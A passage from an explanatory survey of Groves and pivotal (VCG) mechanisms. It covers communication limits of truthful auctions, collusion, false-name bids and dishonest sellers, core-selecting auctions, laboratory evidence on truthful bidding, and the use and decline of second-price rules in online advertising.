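These results concern computing time, and they treat picking a favourite bundle at given prices as too hard for a bidder, because it is NP-hard in the worst case. Real bidders might manage this choice, and if they can, posted prices do much better. The remaining question is then how much the bidders must communicate. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a universally truthful mechanism that loses at most a factor proportional to log log m, where m is the number of items. It either posts a price for each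 item or offers all the items at one price. It covers all submodular valuations and the wider XOS class, in which a bidder has several lists of item values and a bundle is worth its highest total on any list. Earlier guarantees improved from √m in 2005 to log m and then to (log log m)² in 2021. With a million items, and ignoring constants, log log m is about 4, while the best deterministic mechanism loses a factor of over 200. Algorithms that need not be truthful lose only a constant factor.

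Proving that some loss is unavoidable has been much harder. In *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) proved the first gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary algorithms in terms of communication. With two XOS bidders, an ordinary algorithm guarantees 3/4 of the best total, while a deterministic truthful mechanism with manageable communication cannot guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240. Their proof uses a theorem by Shahar Dobzinski, which converts any such truthful mechanism for two bidders into one where both send a single short message at the same time. They then show that short simultaneous messages cannot reach 3/4.

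The gap is tiny, and the method works only for two bidders. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proves a gap for three bidders, where truthful mechanisms can guarantee at most 36.6% of the best total value and ordinary algorithms can guarantee 50%. Each bidder either wants a single bundle or values two bundles together at no more than the sum of their separate values. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows that this gap doesn't carry over to large numbers of bidders, because ordinary algorithms then cannot guarantee more than a third either.

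Much larger gaps appear if truth must be a dominant strategy at every point of a conversation. The mechanisms in this line of work are mostly ex post truthful, which is enough if every other bidder behaves as an honest bidder with some valuation would. But when bidders talk in turns, a rival could push up the price if bidder 1 says one thing and give way if bidder 1 says another. No honest bidder would behave this way, whatever their valuation, but bidder 1 may do better by lying to such a rival. The designer can prevent this by making everybody commit at once, but then the messages become too long.

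*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu 2026) studies how far deterministic mechanisms fall short of the best total value when people join willingly and bidders are never paid. If the items are substitutes, the pivotal mechanism finds the best division with little communication and is ex post truthful. Under the dominant-strategy standard, however, any such mechanism with manageable communication falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the seventh root of m/log m, where m is the number of items. With general valuations the factor is m/log m, which the best short list already achieves.

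## Can coalitions, false names or a dishonest seller defeat it?

No neighbour can gain by lying alone in the pivotal mechanism, but two can gain by lying together. If B and C each report −60, the total is 50 − 60 − 60 = −70 and the neighbours don't build the path. Without either B's or C's report, the total would still be negative, at −10, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays. They avoid losses of 20 and 10, and the group loses a project worth 20.

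B and C don't need a contract, because neither gains by reporting truthfully while the other reports −60. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) argue that when people can talk but cannot make binding commitments, only self-enforcing agreements like this one are meaningful.

The plan is risky if B and C don't know A's value. If A reported 100, the total would be −20, but the neighbours would build the path if either B's or C's report were left out. B and C would each pay 40 to avoid losses of 20 and 10. B would do better to break the agreement, report −20 and lose only 20.

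Collusion can also help the group. Suppose A persuades B to report +10. The neighbours still build the path, but the reports of B and C now add up to zero, so A no longer pays the charge of 30. If A gives B 25 of the 30 saved, both are better off than under honest reports, and no money leaves the group.

### Why no Groves mechanism resists every coalition

No choice of the functions h_i prevents such plans. Green and Laffont's *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979) proves that no truthful and efficient mechanism resists coalitions, even if it only has to resist those of one particular size. Elaine Bennett and David Conn had independently proved the impossibility for the case where any coalition may form.

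The proof treats the coalition as a single participant. Suppose honest reporting is best for B and C separately and also for the two acting together.

1. The pair is then like one participant, whose value is the sum of their values and whose transfer is the sum of their transfers. By the uniqueness theorem, the pair's transfer must equal A's reported value for the decision plus a term that the pair cannot affect.
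2. Let A report zero. The pair's transfer is then the same whatever the neighbours decide, so the transfers to B and C always add up to a fixed amount.
3. Taking this amount away leaves a truthful, efficient and balanced mechanism for two people. No such mechanism exists if each person's value could be anything from −1 to 2.

Collusion is difficult to handle when the designer doesn't know who will collude. If the designer does know, they can simply ask each coalition for one joint report.

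Laffont and Maskin show that when the decision is a quantity, a Groves mechanism cannot resist collusion if even one pair of people might collude. Suppose housemates 1 and 2 might collude over the thermostat. For housemate 1 to be honest alone, any change in 1's report must alter 1's transfer by just enough to cancel its effect on 1's comfort. For the pair to be honest, the changes in both transfers must cancel the effects on both people, so 1's report must also leave housemate 2 as well off as before. Housemate 2's transfer can then depend on the reports only through the temperature, and the price of one more degree must equal what that degree is worth to housemate 2. But if a third housemate's ideal is 21, the efficient setting is 21 degrees whether the ideals of 1 and 2 are 18 and 24 or 20 and 22. The price must therefore be the same in both cases, although an extra degree is worth about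 3 to housemate 2 in the first and about 1 in the second.

Some larger coalitions are easier to resist. Laffont and Maskin construct transfers for four housemates that resist manipulation by any one of them and by one particular group of three. A mechanism resists a plan by the whole group exactly when its budget always balances, because the group then has no outside money to gain or save. The balanced thermostat mechanism therefore resists the whole group, but it doesn't resist pairs. With ideals of 18, 21 and 24 degrees, the first two housemates together receive 1.5 if everyone reports truthfully. If both report 19.5, the setting stays at 21 degrees and they receive 2.25, all paid by the third.

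### How much can a coalition gain?

Green and Laffont qualify their own theorem by arguing that small coalitions gain little in large groups. They study the pivotal mechanism with a yes-or-no project, where the coalition does not know the others' values and expects them to average zero. The members do best if they all report the same number, which in a large population is close to the coalition's total value. Ten people who each value a park at 5 would each report about 50. But the chance that these reports change the decision falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the population, and so does the expected gain. If the population is 100 times as large, the same coalition can expect to gain about a tenth as much.

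In a larger population, there are also more people with extreme values who could form a coalition. Green and Laffont show that the gain per member still tends to zero for coalitions smaller than about the sixth root of the population, which is only ten people in a million. For larger coalitions they offer only informal arguments: members would have to enforce the agreement on one another, exaggeration on that scale would be easy to notice, and the authorities could infiltrate the group. These arguments are weaker against existing organisations, such as trade associations, which have already done most of the organising.

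### Designs that resist collusion

A designer who requires only Bayesian truthfulness can do much better. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) starts with a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is private and could be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the supplier with the lower bid wins and receives the other's bid, which is 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, they agree beforehand who should win and the other bids 1, so the buyer pays 1.

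In Che and Kim's solution, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, who must then pay the other supplier that supplier's bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The higher bidder receives 0.67, pays 0.6 to the other supplier and keeps the difference. The two suppliers together always receive 2/3, and the cheaper one always does the job, so they cannot gain by coordinating their bids.

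Che and Kim extend this idea, which they call selling the firm to the coalition, to a wide range of problems. It moves all the risk to the participants, so it works only if they don't mind risk. With costs of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the second supplier receives 0.67 and must pay out 0.7. It also relies on shared beliefs about costs. The suppliers could also agree to stay away whenever both their costs exceed 2/3. Che and Kim (2009), in *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, study collusion over participation and find that the seller can still earn as much as in the best auction without collusion if, for example, at least one bidder stays outside the ring.

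The expected externality mechanism also balances its budget, but *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism for Dynamic* (Csóka, 2026) shows how two of three participants can exploit it. In its example, each participant's value for a project is equally likely to be −6 or 10. If the first participant's value is −6 and the second's is 10, the first can report 10 instead of −6. This raises their joint payoff from 1 to 6 if the third reports −6, and from 3 to 4 if the third reports 10.

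The weakness is that all the others share the cost of each person's expected term equally, regardless of whom the report affects. In Csóka's alternative, participants report in order, and each one compensates every other participant for any fall the report causes in that participant's expected payoff, or collects any rise. Before any report, each participant can expect a payoff of 3. If the first reports −6, the project becomes less likely and the other two can each expect only 2.5, so the first pays each of them 0.5. The second and third reports are handled the same way. An honest participant's payoff, averaged over their own two possible values, is then 3 whatever the others report. Since the three payoffs total at most 9 on average, a coalition cannot gain on average by misreporting. The designer must know the probabilities of the values, and the values must be independent.

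### When the winners pay nothing

Coalitions are a particular problem in auctions of several items, where the pivotal mechanism can also raise very little money from honest bidders. Suppose bidder 1 values two items together at 9 and one alone at nothing, while bidders 2 and 3 each want one item and value it at 10. Bidders 2 and 3 win. If bidder 2 were absent, the best total value for the others would be 10, from giving bidder 3 an item, and they already get 10 with bidder 2 present. So bidder 2 pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does bidder 3. The seller receives nothing for the two items, although bidder 1 would have paid 9 for them.

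Without bidder 3, bidder 2 would have won and paid 9, so the extra bidder reduces the seller's revenue by 9. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give a similar example with broadcasting licences worth billions of dollars. They consider the low revenue enough to rule out the mechanism for most practical purposes.

Even bidders who would lose by bidding truthfully can gain by colluding. If bidders 2 and 3 valued an item at only 4 each, bidder 1 should win. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 10, they each get an item and pay nothing.

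*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) describes something similar in an American spectrum auction of 2016–17, where the government used the pivotal mechanism to decide which exact frequencies each winner would get. In one area, T-Mobile had bid $3.5 million for its frequencies and U.S. Cellular $8.7 million, and nobody paid anything.

### The core

Economists judge such outcomes by whether they are in the core, meaning that no group of people could trade among themselves and all end up better off. In the example, the pivotal outcome is not in the core, because the seller and bidder 1 would both gain from a private deal at any price between 0 and 9. An outcome is in the core only if bidders 2 and 3 pay at least 9 between them.

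Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the pivotal mechanism gives each bidder the highest payoff available to that bidder in any core outcome. In the core, bidder 2 could pay nothing if bidder 3 paid 9, and vice versa. Under the pivotal mechanism both pay nothing, so the seller receives nothing from them.

A core-selecting auction keeps the efficient allocation but raises payments until the outcome is in the core, judged by the reported values. Maniyar reports that Day and Milgrom proposed in 2008 keeping the total payment as low as the core allows, and that Day and Cramton proposed in 2012 choosing whichever of these lowest payments are closest to the pivotal payments. In the example, bidders 2 and 3 would then pay 4.5 each.

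Truthful reporting is then no longer a dominant strategy. If bidder 2 reports 6 instead of 10, the pivotal payments become 0 for bidder 2 and 3 for bidder 3. The closest payments that add up to 9 are 3 and 6, so the lie lowers bidder 2's payment by 1.5. Bidders 2 and 3 each want the other to pay more of the 9 needed to beat bidder 1, but if both report 4, bidder 1 wins. Maniyar notes that, on sufficiently rich domains, a truthful and efficient auction that always ends in the core must use the pivotal payments, which are sometimes outside the core, so no other payment formula solves the problem there.

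### When the problem disappears

The pivotal outcome is in the core exactly when the bidders are substitutes, meaning that removing any group of them lowers total value by at least the sum of the losses from removing each member alone. In the example, removing bidder 2 or bidder 3 alone lowers the total from 20 to 10, a loss of 10 each. Removing both lowers it to 9, a loss of 11, which is less than the 20 that the condition requires.

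The auctioneer can guarantee this condition if the items are substitutes for every bidder. Suppose that bidder 1 offered 4.5 for either item and 9 for both. Bidders 2 and 3 would then pay 4.5 each, and the seller would receive 9. Two losing bidders who each value an item at 4 could no longer gain by both bidding 10, because each would pay 4.5.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that no weaker condition rules out these problems. Suppose bidders may have any valuation that adds up the values of the items. If even one bidder might also have a valuation for which the items are not substitutes, all of these problems can occur for some valuations of the other bidders. This is awkward because package auctions are most useful when items are worth more together.

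Winners can gain by colluding even when the items are substitutes. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, describe two bidders and two items. The first bidder values the items at 10 and 9, the second at 9 and 10, and both value the pair at 18. If they bid truthfully, each wins their favourite and pays 8. If both claim to want only their favourite, each still wins it but pays nothing.

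A core outcome can also leave the seller with nothing. In Maniyar's example, two buyers with values of 10 and 8 each want one of three identical licences, and the outcome in which they pay nothing is in the core. The core also includes a division that gives 6 to the seller and 6 to each buyer, which Maniyar shows is the most equal one. But no truthful and efficient auction can always produce the most equal division, so Maniyar proposes a bargaining game in which everyone knows everyone's values.

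### False names

Bidders 2 and 3 might be the same person. Suppose that one bidder wants both items at 10 each and competes only with bidder 1. This bidder pays 9 for both items under one name, but pays nothing by using two names and bidding 10 for one item under each. If two separate bidders merged into one company, their total payment would rise from 0 to 9.

Yokoo and colleagues call such bids false-name bids. On the internet they are easier than collusion, since a second e-mail address is cheap and the bidder doesn't have to find or trust a partner. The same trick works for the path if the designer doesn't know who lives on the street, since B could report −60 under two names and stop the path without paying anything.

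Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for several items can be efficient and also make honest bidding under a single name a dominant strategy.

1. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one item, at 10, and should win. Either would still win with any bid above 2, so in a truthful auction neither pays more than 2.
2. A single bidder who values the items at 10 each could pose as these two people. To prevent this, the auctioneer cannot charge that bidder more than 4 for the pair.
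3. A bidder who values the items at 5 each should lose, because 10 is less than 12. But by claiming to value them at 10 each, this bidder gets both for at most 4.

A bidder can't gain by using false names in the pivotal mechanism if the items are substitutes for all bidders and the auctioneer accepts only reports consistent with this. Otherwise the auctioneer has to give up some efficiency to prevent such gains. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that resists false names and, in simulations, created more value than always selling all the items as one bundle.

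Another option is to have winners pay their own bids. Csóka points out that a coalition then gains nothing from using separate identities that it could not get by bidding openly as a consortium. To beat bidder 1, bidders 2 and 3 must offer more than 9 in total, however many names they use. But bidders must again guess how low they can bid.

### Sellers who invent bids

A second-price auction also relies on the seller's honesty. In the painting example, with bids of 100, 70 and 40, the winner should pay 70. A seller who has seen the sealed bids can claim to have received another of 99 and charge 99, and the winner cannot tell. In the two-item auction, an invented offer of 19 for the pair would make bidders 2 and 3 pay 9 each instead of nothing.

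Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would notice. They study a seller who wants to earn as much as possible from one item. Under standard assumptions, the only credible auction with a single round of sealed bids is the first-price auction. Inventing a bid is useless there because the winner pays their own bid. The only credible auction in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy is the ascending auction with a suitable minimum price. A seller can therefore have any two of a single round, truthfulness and credibility, but not all three.

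In an ascending auction, the seller never learns the most the winner would have paid, so inventing a rival bidder risks losing the sale. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the second-last bidder drops out at 70. The seller could pretend that someone is still bidding, up to 80. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 100, so they would stay in only two times out of three, and the seller would earn about 53 on average instead of 70. An invented rival would raise the seller's average revenue only at prices below 50, and the seller could get the same benefit openly by setting a minimum price of 50.

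Encryption may help because, as Ausubel and Milgrom note, it can let people check the result of a sealed-bid auction without revealing the bids. The seller could still enter a fake bid before seeing the real ones, but that is as risky as setting a high minimum price.

A designer who keeps the payments faces the same temptation outside auctions. If the person running the vote on the path invents a fourth neighbour who reports −19, the total is still positive, at +1, so the path goes ahead, but A's charge rises from 30 to 49.

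## Do people report truthfully in experiments and real markets?

Even with an honest designer and no collusion, a truthful mechanism leads to good decisions only if people report the truth. Economists can test whether people do so in a laboratory, where they assign each person's true value and therefore know it.

### Second-price auctions

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, had business and economics students at the University of Houston bid for an imaginary item. In each round, every student privately learned what the item was worth to them, with all amounts between $0 and $28.30 equally likely. The highest bidder earned their value minus the second-highest bid, in real money. After each round, everyone saw all the bids and the value each bidder had been given. The table counts a bid within 5 cents of the bidder's value as equal to it.

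| | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Bids below value | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Bids equal to value | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Bids above value | 67.2% | 57.9% |

On average the students bid about a dollar above their value, whether that value was high or low. This counts against spite as an explanation, because bidders who only wanted to make the winner pay more would add most when their own value was low. The students also responded to the payment rule in the direction theory predicts. About 90% of bids were below value when the winner paid their own bid, and more than 80% were above value when the winner paid the third-highest bid.

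Overbidding persisted partly because it loses bidders little money. Suppose a bidder with a value of $20 bids $21 against four rivals who bid truthfully. The extra dollar matters only if the highest rival bid falls between $20 and $21, which happens about 5% of the time, and the bidder then loses about 50 cents. The average cost is less than 3 cents per round. In the experiment, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, but because only one of the five bidders won each round, each student lost money in only 5% of rounds. Kagel and Levin suggest that people start out believing a higher bid improves their chances at no cost, and most rounds seem to confirm this. Only 2 of the 21 students finished by bidding their exact value for five or more rounds in a row.

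The same rule works much better as an ascending auction, where truthful bidding means dropping out when the price reaches one's value. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared the two formats. In sealed second-price auctions, prices stayed above the prediction. In ascending auctions, bidders overbid for a few rounds and then settled on the dominant strategy. Enjoyment of winning alone does not seem to explain this difference, because it should also have made people stay too long in ascending auctions. Kagel and Levin point out that anyone who wins an ascending auction at a price above their value is certain to lose money, so bidders quickly correct the mistake.

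Some earlier experiments found that people learned to bid their value in sealed auctions, but those experiments prohibited bids above value, the most common mistake.

### The pivotal mechanism

Results for the pivotal mechanism were worse. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, each of whom knew only their own value for a project. Fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful. They did not settle on a reason but concluded that "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

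Mori and Kawagoe (2001) tried to find out why subjects misreport by varying what they knew. Some received only the rule. Others also experienced a range of values for the project, and their reports moved closer to the truth. A third group had tables showing their payoff for every combination of reports. According to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, the tables raised the share of truthful reports from 16% to 47%.

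The tables did not change anybody's incentives, so misunderstanding those incentives must have caused much of the original failure. But even with tables, more than half of the reports were false. The two main explanations are that many lies do not lower the liar's payoff and that people cannot easily see why truth is best.

### Lies that cost nothing

In the path example, B gets the same result from any report above −40. Mori and Kawagoe argue that such ties make it hard for subjects to discover that truthful reporting is the only dominant strategy, since they would have to compare it with each lie under every possible combination of the others' reports. This is even harder in a large group, where one report almost never changes the result.

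Lies that are harmless individually can also combine to produce a bad decision, as when B and C each report −60 and stop the path. Neither can change the decision by reporting truthfully alone, and A could get the path built only by paying 120. Nobody gains by changing their own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the path is worth building. A second-price auction has similar equilibria. If the bidder who values the painting at 40 bids 120 and the others bid nothing, that bidder gets the painting for free and nobody gains by bidding differently.

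Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a mechanism secure if everyone has a dominant strategy, playing these strategies leads to the intended outcome, and every Nash equilibrium leads to that outcome too. People who miss their dominant strategy but respond sensibly to what others do will then still reach the intended outcome if they settle on an equilibrium.

Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule can be securely implemented exactly when it is truthful and has the rectangular property. This property requires reports r to lead to the same outcome as the true valuations v whenever each participant i, given the others' reports in r, gets the same payoff from r_i as from the truth. The path example lacks this property because the reports (50, −60, −60) meet the condition but lead to a different decision from the true values (50, −20, −10). Saijo and colleagues also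 show that no secure mechanism always makes the efficient decision about a yes-or-no project.

Efficient secure mechanisms do exist when the decision is a quantity. Suppose that two housemates share a thermostat as before, but each loses the full square of the distance from their ideal temperature. Under the simplest Groves mechanism, a housemate who overstates their ideal by e moves the setting e/2 away from the average. This lowers the total value, and so their own payoff, by 2(e/2)² = e²/2. The loss is the same whatever the other person reports, so truth is the only best response and the only equilibrium.

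### A test of secure mechanisms

Timothy Cason, Tatsuyoshi Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato compared the two cases in an experiment published in 2006. *Secure Implementation: Theory and Experiments*, a 2007 article in Japanese by Saijo and Yamato, describes the design. Eighty students in Tokyo and at Purdue University in Indiana played in pairs, with a new partner each round. They saw only payoff tables, with no explanation of the mechanism, and chose one of 25 numbers.

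Half of the students used a pivotal mechanism to decide on a project worth −6 to one person and 8 to the other. The rest used the secure Groves mechanism above, with ideals of 12 and 17. Each mechanism produced 180 pairs of choices.

| | Pivotal mechanism | Secure Groves mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both played a dominant strategy | 90 (50%) | 146 (81%) |

The secure version clearly did better, but the reason is less clear. In the pivotal version, about half of the possible Nash equilibria led to the wrong decision, yet the students reached one of these only once in 180 attempts. Another 60 pairs deviated from the dominant strategies but reached an equilibrium with the right decision. The other 29 pairs were not in equilibrium and rejected the project. Bad equilibria therefore explain little of the pivotal version's worse performance. The results fit the simpler explanation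 that people report more accurately when inaccurate reports lower their payoffs.

Under the pivotal version, the students also had a reason to prefer the wrong decision. If both reported honestly, the project went ahead and the second person paid a charge of 6. The pair's total payoff was then −6 + 8 − 6 = −4, compared with zero if they rejected the project. Saijo and Yamato describe this as a pressure against playing the dominant strategies.

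Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions, again with pairs of subjects and payoff tables. A project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other, and both knew these figures. Under voluntary contributions, each person offers an amount, and the project goes ahead if the offers cover the cost. Otherwise both keep their money. Voluntary contributions left fewer people worse off and achieved more of the possible gain. This is not surprising, because honest reports in the pivotal mechanism leave the first person worse off by 1, and another 1, half of the project's net value of 2, leaves the group. The 2018 draft of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* found that the pivotal mechanism made the right decision more often, but the published version reports no significant difference.

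Pairs who know each other's values have an easier task than the groups for which Clarke and Groves designed their mechanisms, whose members' values are private. In a 2006 experiment by Paul Healy, groups of five chose the level of a public good without knowing one another's preferences. According to Homma and colleagues, Healy found that the Groves mechanism was the most efficient of the five he tested, one of which was voluntary contributions. The level could vary continuously, so false reports would usually have changed the outcome.

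Healy also tested the Groves–Ledyard mechanism. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, cites an experiment in which the same subjects needed several hundred repetitions to reach the mechanism's equilibrium.

### Seeing that truth is best

The other explanation for false reports is that many people find the reasoning behind honesty unnatural. A bidder in a second-price auction has to consider each possible highest rival bid separately and notice that an honest bid does at least as well as any other in every case. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for mechanisms, meant for people who do not reason case by case.

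A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, with both judged from the earliest point at which the two strategies call for different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy and these strategies together lead to the intended outcome.

Kawagoe (2022), in *An Overview of Behavioural Mechanism Design* (in Japanese), gives an example of a sealed second-price auction in which a bidder who values an item at $10 chooses between bidding $10 and $11. The worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and gain nothing. The best result of bidding $11 is to win at a low price, say $8, and gain $2. Since $2 is more than nothing, honest bidding is not obviously dominant. This comparison is misleading because a bid of $10 would also have won at $8, but a person who doesn't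 compare the two bids against the same competing bid won't notice this.

In an ascending auction, the same bidder makes a series of simple choices. Suppose the price has reached $8. Dropping out earns nothing, and staying in until $10 earns nothing at worst. Once the price reaches $10, leaving earns nothing and staying in cannot earn a profit. At each point, the worst result of the honest strategy is at least as good as the best result of the alternative, so the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof.

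An open procedure doesn't help the neighbours in the same way. The first person to reveal something about their value doesn't know the others' values. Suppose A goes first, and the designer asks whether the path is worth at least 40 to A. If A truthfully says yes, the path may still fail because the others object strongly, and A gets nothing. If A falsely says no, the others may want the path so much that it goes ahead anyway at no charge, and A gains 50. Honesty is still dominant in the pivotal mechanism, but it isn't obviously dominant for whoever answers first.

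Li tested the idea with groups of four students, who dropped out of ascending auctions close to their values but made larger errors in sealed second-price auctions. The effect also appeared in a game without payments, in which students chose among prizes in a random order. When they all submitted rankings in advance, about 36% of games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with about 7% when each student picked a prize on their turn.

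In a 2022 paper, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auction experiment and added three formats between the sealed and the ascending auction. Bidding improved when subjects watched a price clock rise after submitting sealed bids, although this does not make truthful bidding obviously dominant. It improved again when bidders could see others drop out. But letting them decide during the auction when to quit, the change that matters in Li's theory, had no significant effect. The ascending format does help people, but perhaps by showing them how bids turn into a price rather than by simplifying the logic.

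Advice also helps. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues told bidders in a second-price auction that bidding their true value was a dominant strategy, and more of them then did so. Kawagoe argues that people will not deduce this from the rules alone, and he considers other attempts to design mechanisms for imperfect reasoners unsuccessful so far. In one popular theory, for instance, people choose the best response to rivals who they assume bid at random. In a second-price auction the best response is still to bid truthfully, so this theory cannot explain why people overbid.

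### Stamps and advertisements

Traders used the second-price rule long before Vickrey described it. The economist David Lucking-Reiley found that American stamp dealers were selling collections this way by 1893. Collectors who couldn't attend an auction mailed in the most they were willing to pay, and the auctioneer bid for them against the people in the room. If everyone bids by mail, the highest bidder wins at about the second-highest bid. Online auctions such as eBay's work similarly when bidders enter a maximum and let the software raise their bid as needed.

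According to Shogren, researchers have commonly used second-price auctions in the laboratory to find out what people would pay for products such as new foods. If people overbid as Kagel and Levin's students did, the resulting estimates are too high.

The largest use of Groves mechanisms is in online advertising, where a website sells several slots at once. Google's search auction traditionally charged each advertiser the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose a page has two slots, which bring 100 and 50 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 4. If all three bid honestly, the first advertiser would pay 8 per click and gain 200. By bidding 7 instead, it would take the second slot at 4 per click and gain 300, so the auction is not truthful.

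The pivotal mechanism charges the first advertiser the value the others lose because it takes part. The second advertiser gets 50 fewer clicks, worth 400 to it, and the third loses 50 clicks worth 200. The first advertiser pays 600, or 6 per click, and gains 400. It would gain only 300 from the second slot, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

Hal Varian and Christopher Harris of Google reported in 2014 that Facebook used this mechanism for its advertisements. Google had considered it for search in 2002 but decided against it because its engineers were busy, the mechanism was harder to explain, and, above all, advertisers had learned to bid below their values and would have had to raise their bids. Google introduced it in 2012 for advertisements on other companies' websites, but announced in 2021 that its AdSense service for such sites would move to first-price auctions.

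Meta, Facebook's owner, ranks advertisements by the bid, the estimated chance that the viewer will respond, and the advertisement's quality. By default, advertisers set a budget and a goal and Meta's software chooses the bids, so truthfulness no longer means bidding one's value. An advertiser whose budget would run out before the end of the day does better to bid below its value in every auction, and the software does this automatically.

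Second-price auctions also became less common in the wider market for advertising space, where a publisher may offer the same slot through several exchanges. Suppose one exchange receives bids of 10 and 4 and passes its second price, 4, to the publisher, while another receives bids of 6 and 5 and passes on 5. The publisher sells the slot through the second exchange, although the first had a bidder willing to pay 10. The combination of exchanges isn't truthful, even though each exchange is truthful on its own. Google's advertising exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

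### Why the mechanism remains rare

In a 1990 paper, Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn suggested that second-price auctions were uncommon partly because bidders fear a dishonest seller and partly because an honest bid reveals information that others can use later. Suppose a builder can do a job for 60 and wins the contract at the next-lowest bid of 80. If the bids become public, the builder's suppliers and workers learn that it has 20 to spare and can ask for more. The builder may therefore do better to report a cost of 70, even at the risk of losing the contract. An ascending auction avoids this problem because the winner never reveals its limit.

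The gap between the bid and the price can also embarrass a government. When New Zealand sold radio licences by sealed second-price auctions in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Voters could see how much more the firm had been willing to pay, although the low price did not necessarily mean that the wrong firm had won.

Ausubel and Milgrom add that when several items are sold, bidders must value a huge number of packages and may face budget limits. They also note the mechanism's low revenue and its vulnerability to collusion.

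Groves mechanisms have seen the least practical use in decisions about public goods, the original purpose of Clarke's work. Saijo recalls Leif Johansen's 1977 objection that governments almost never decide on public goods by asking citizens for their valuations. In Japan, Saijo writes, officials typically draft a plan, hold public hearings that mostly attract opponents, revise the draft and send it to a council whose members they have chosen. He argues that economists must first study how such procedures perform, and that even a better mechanism will go unused if officials have no reason to propose it.
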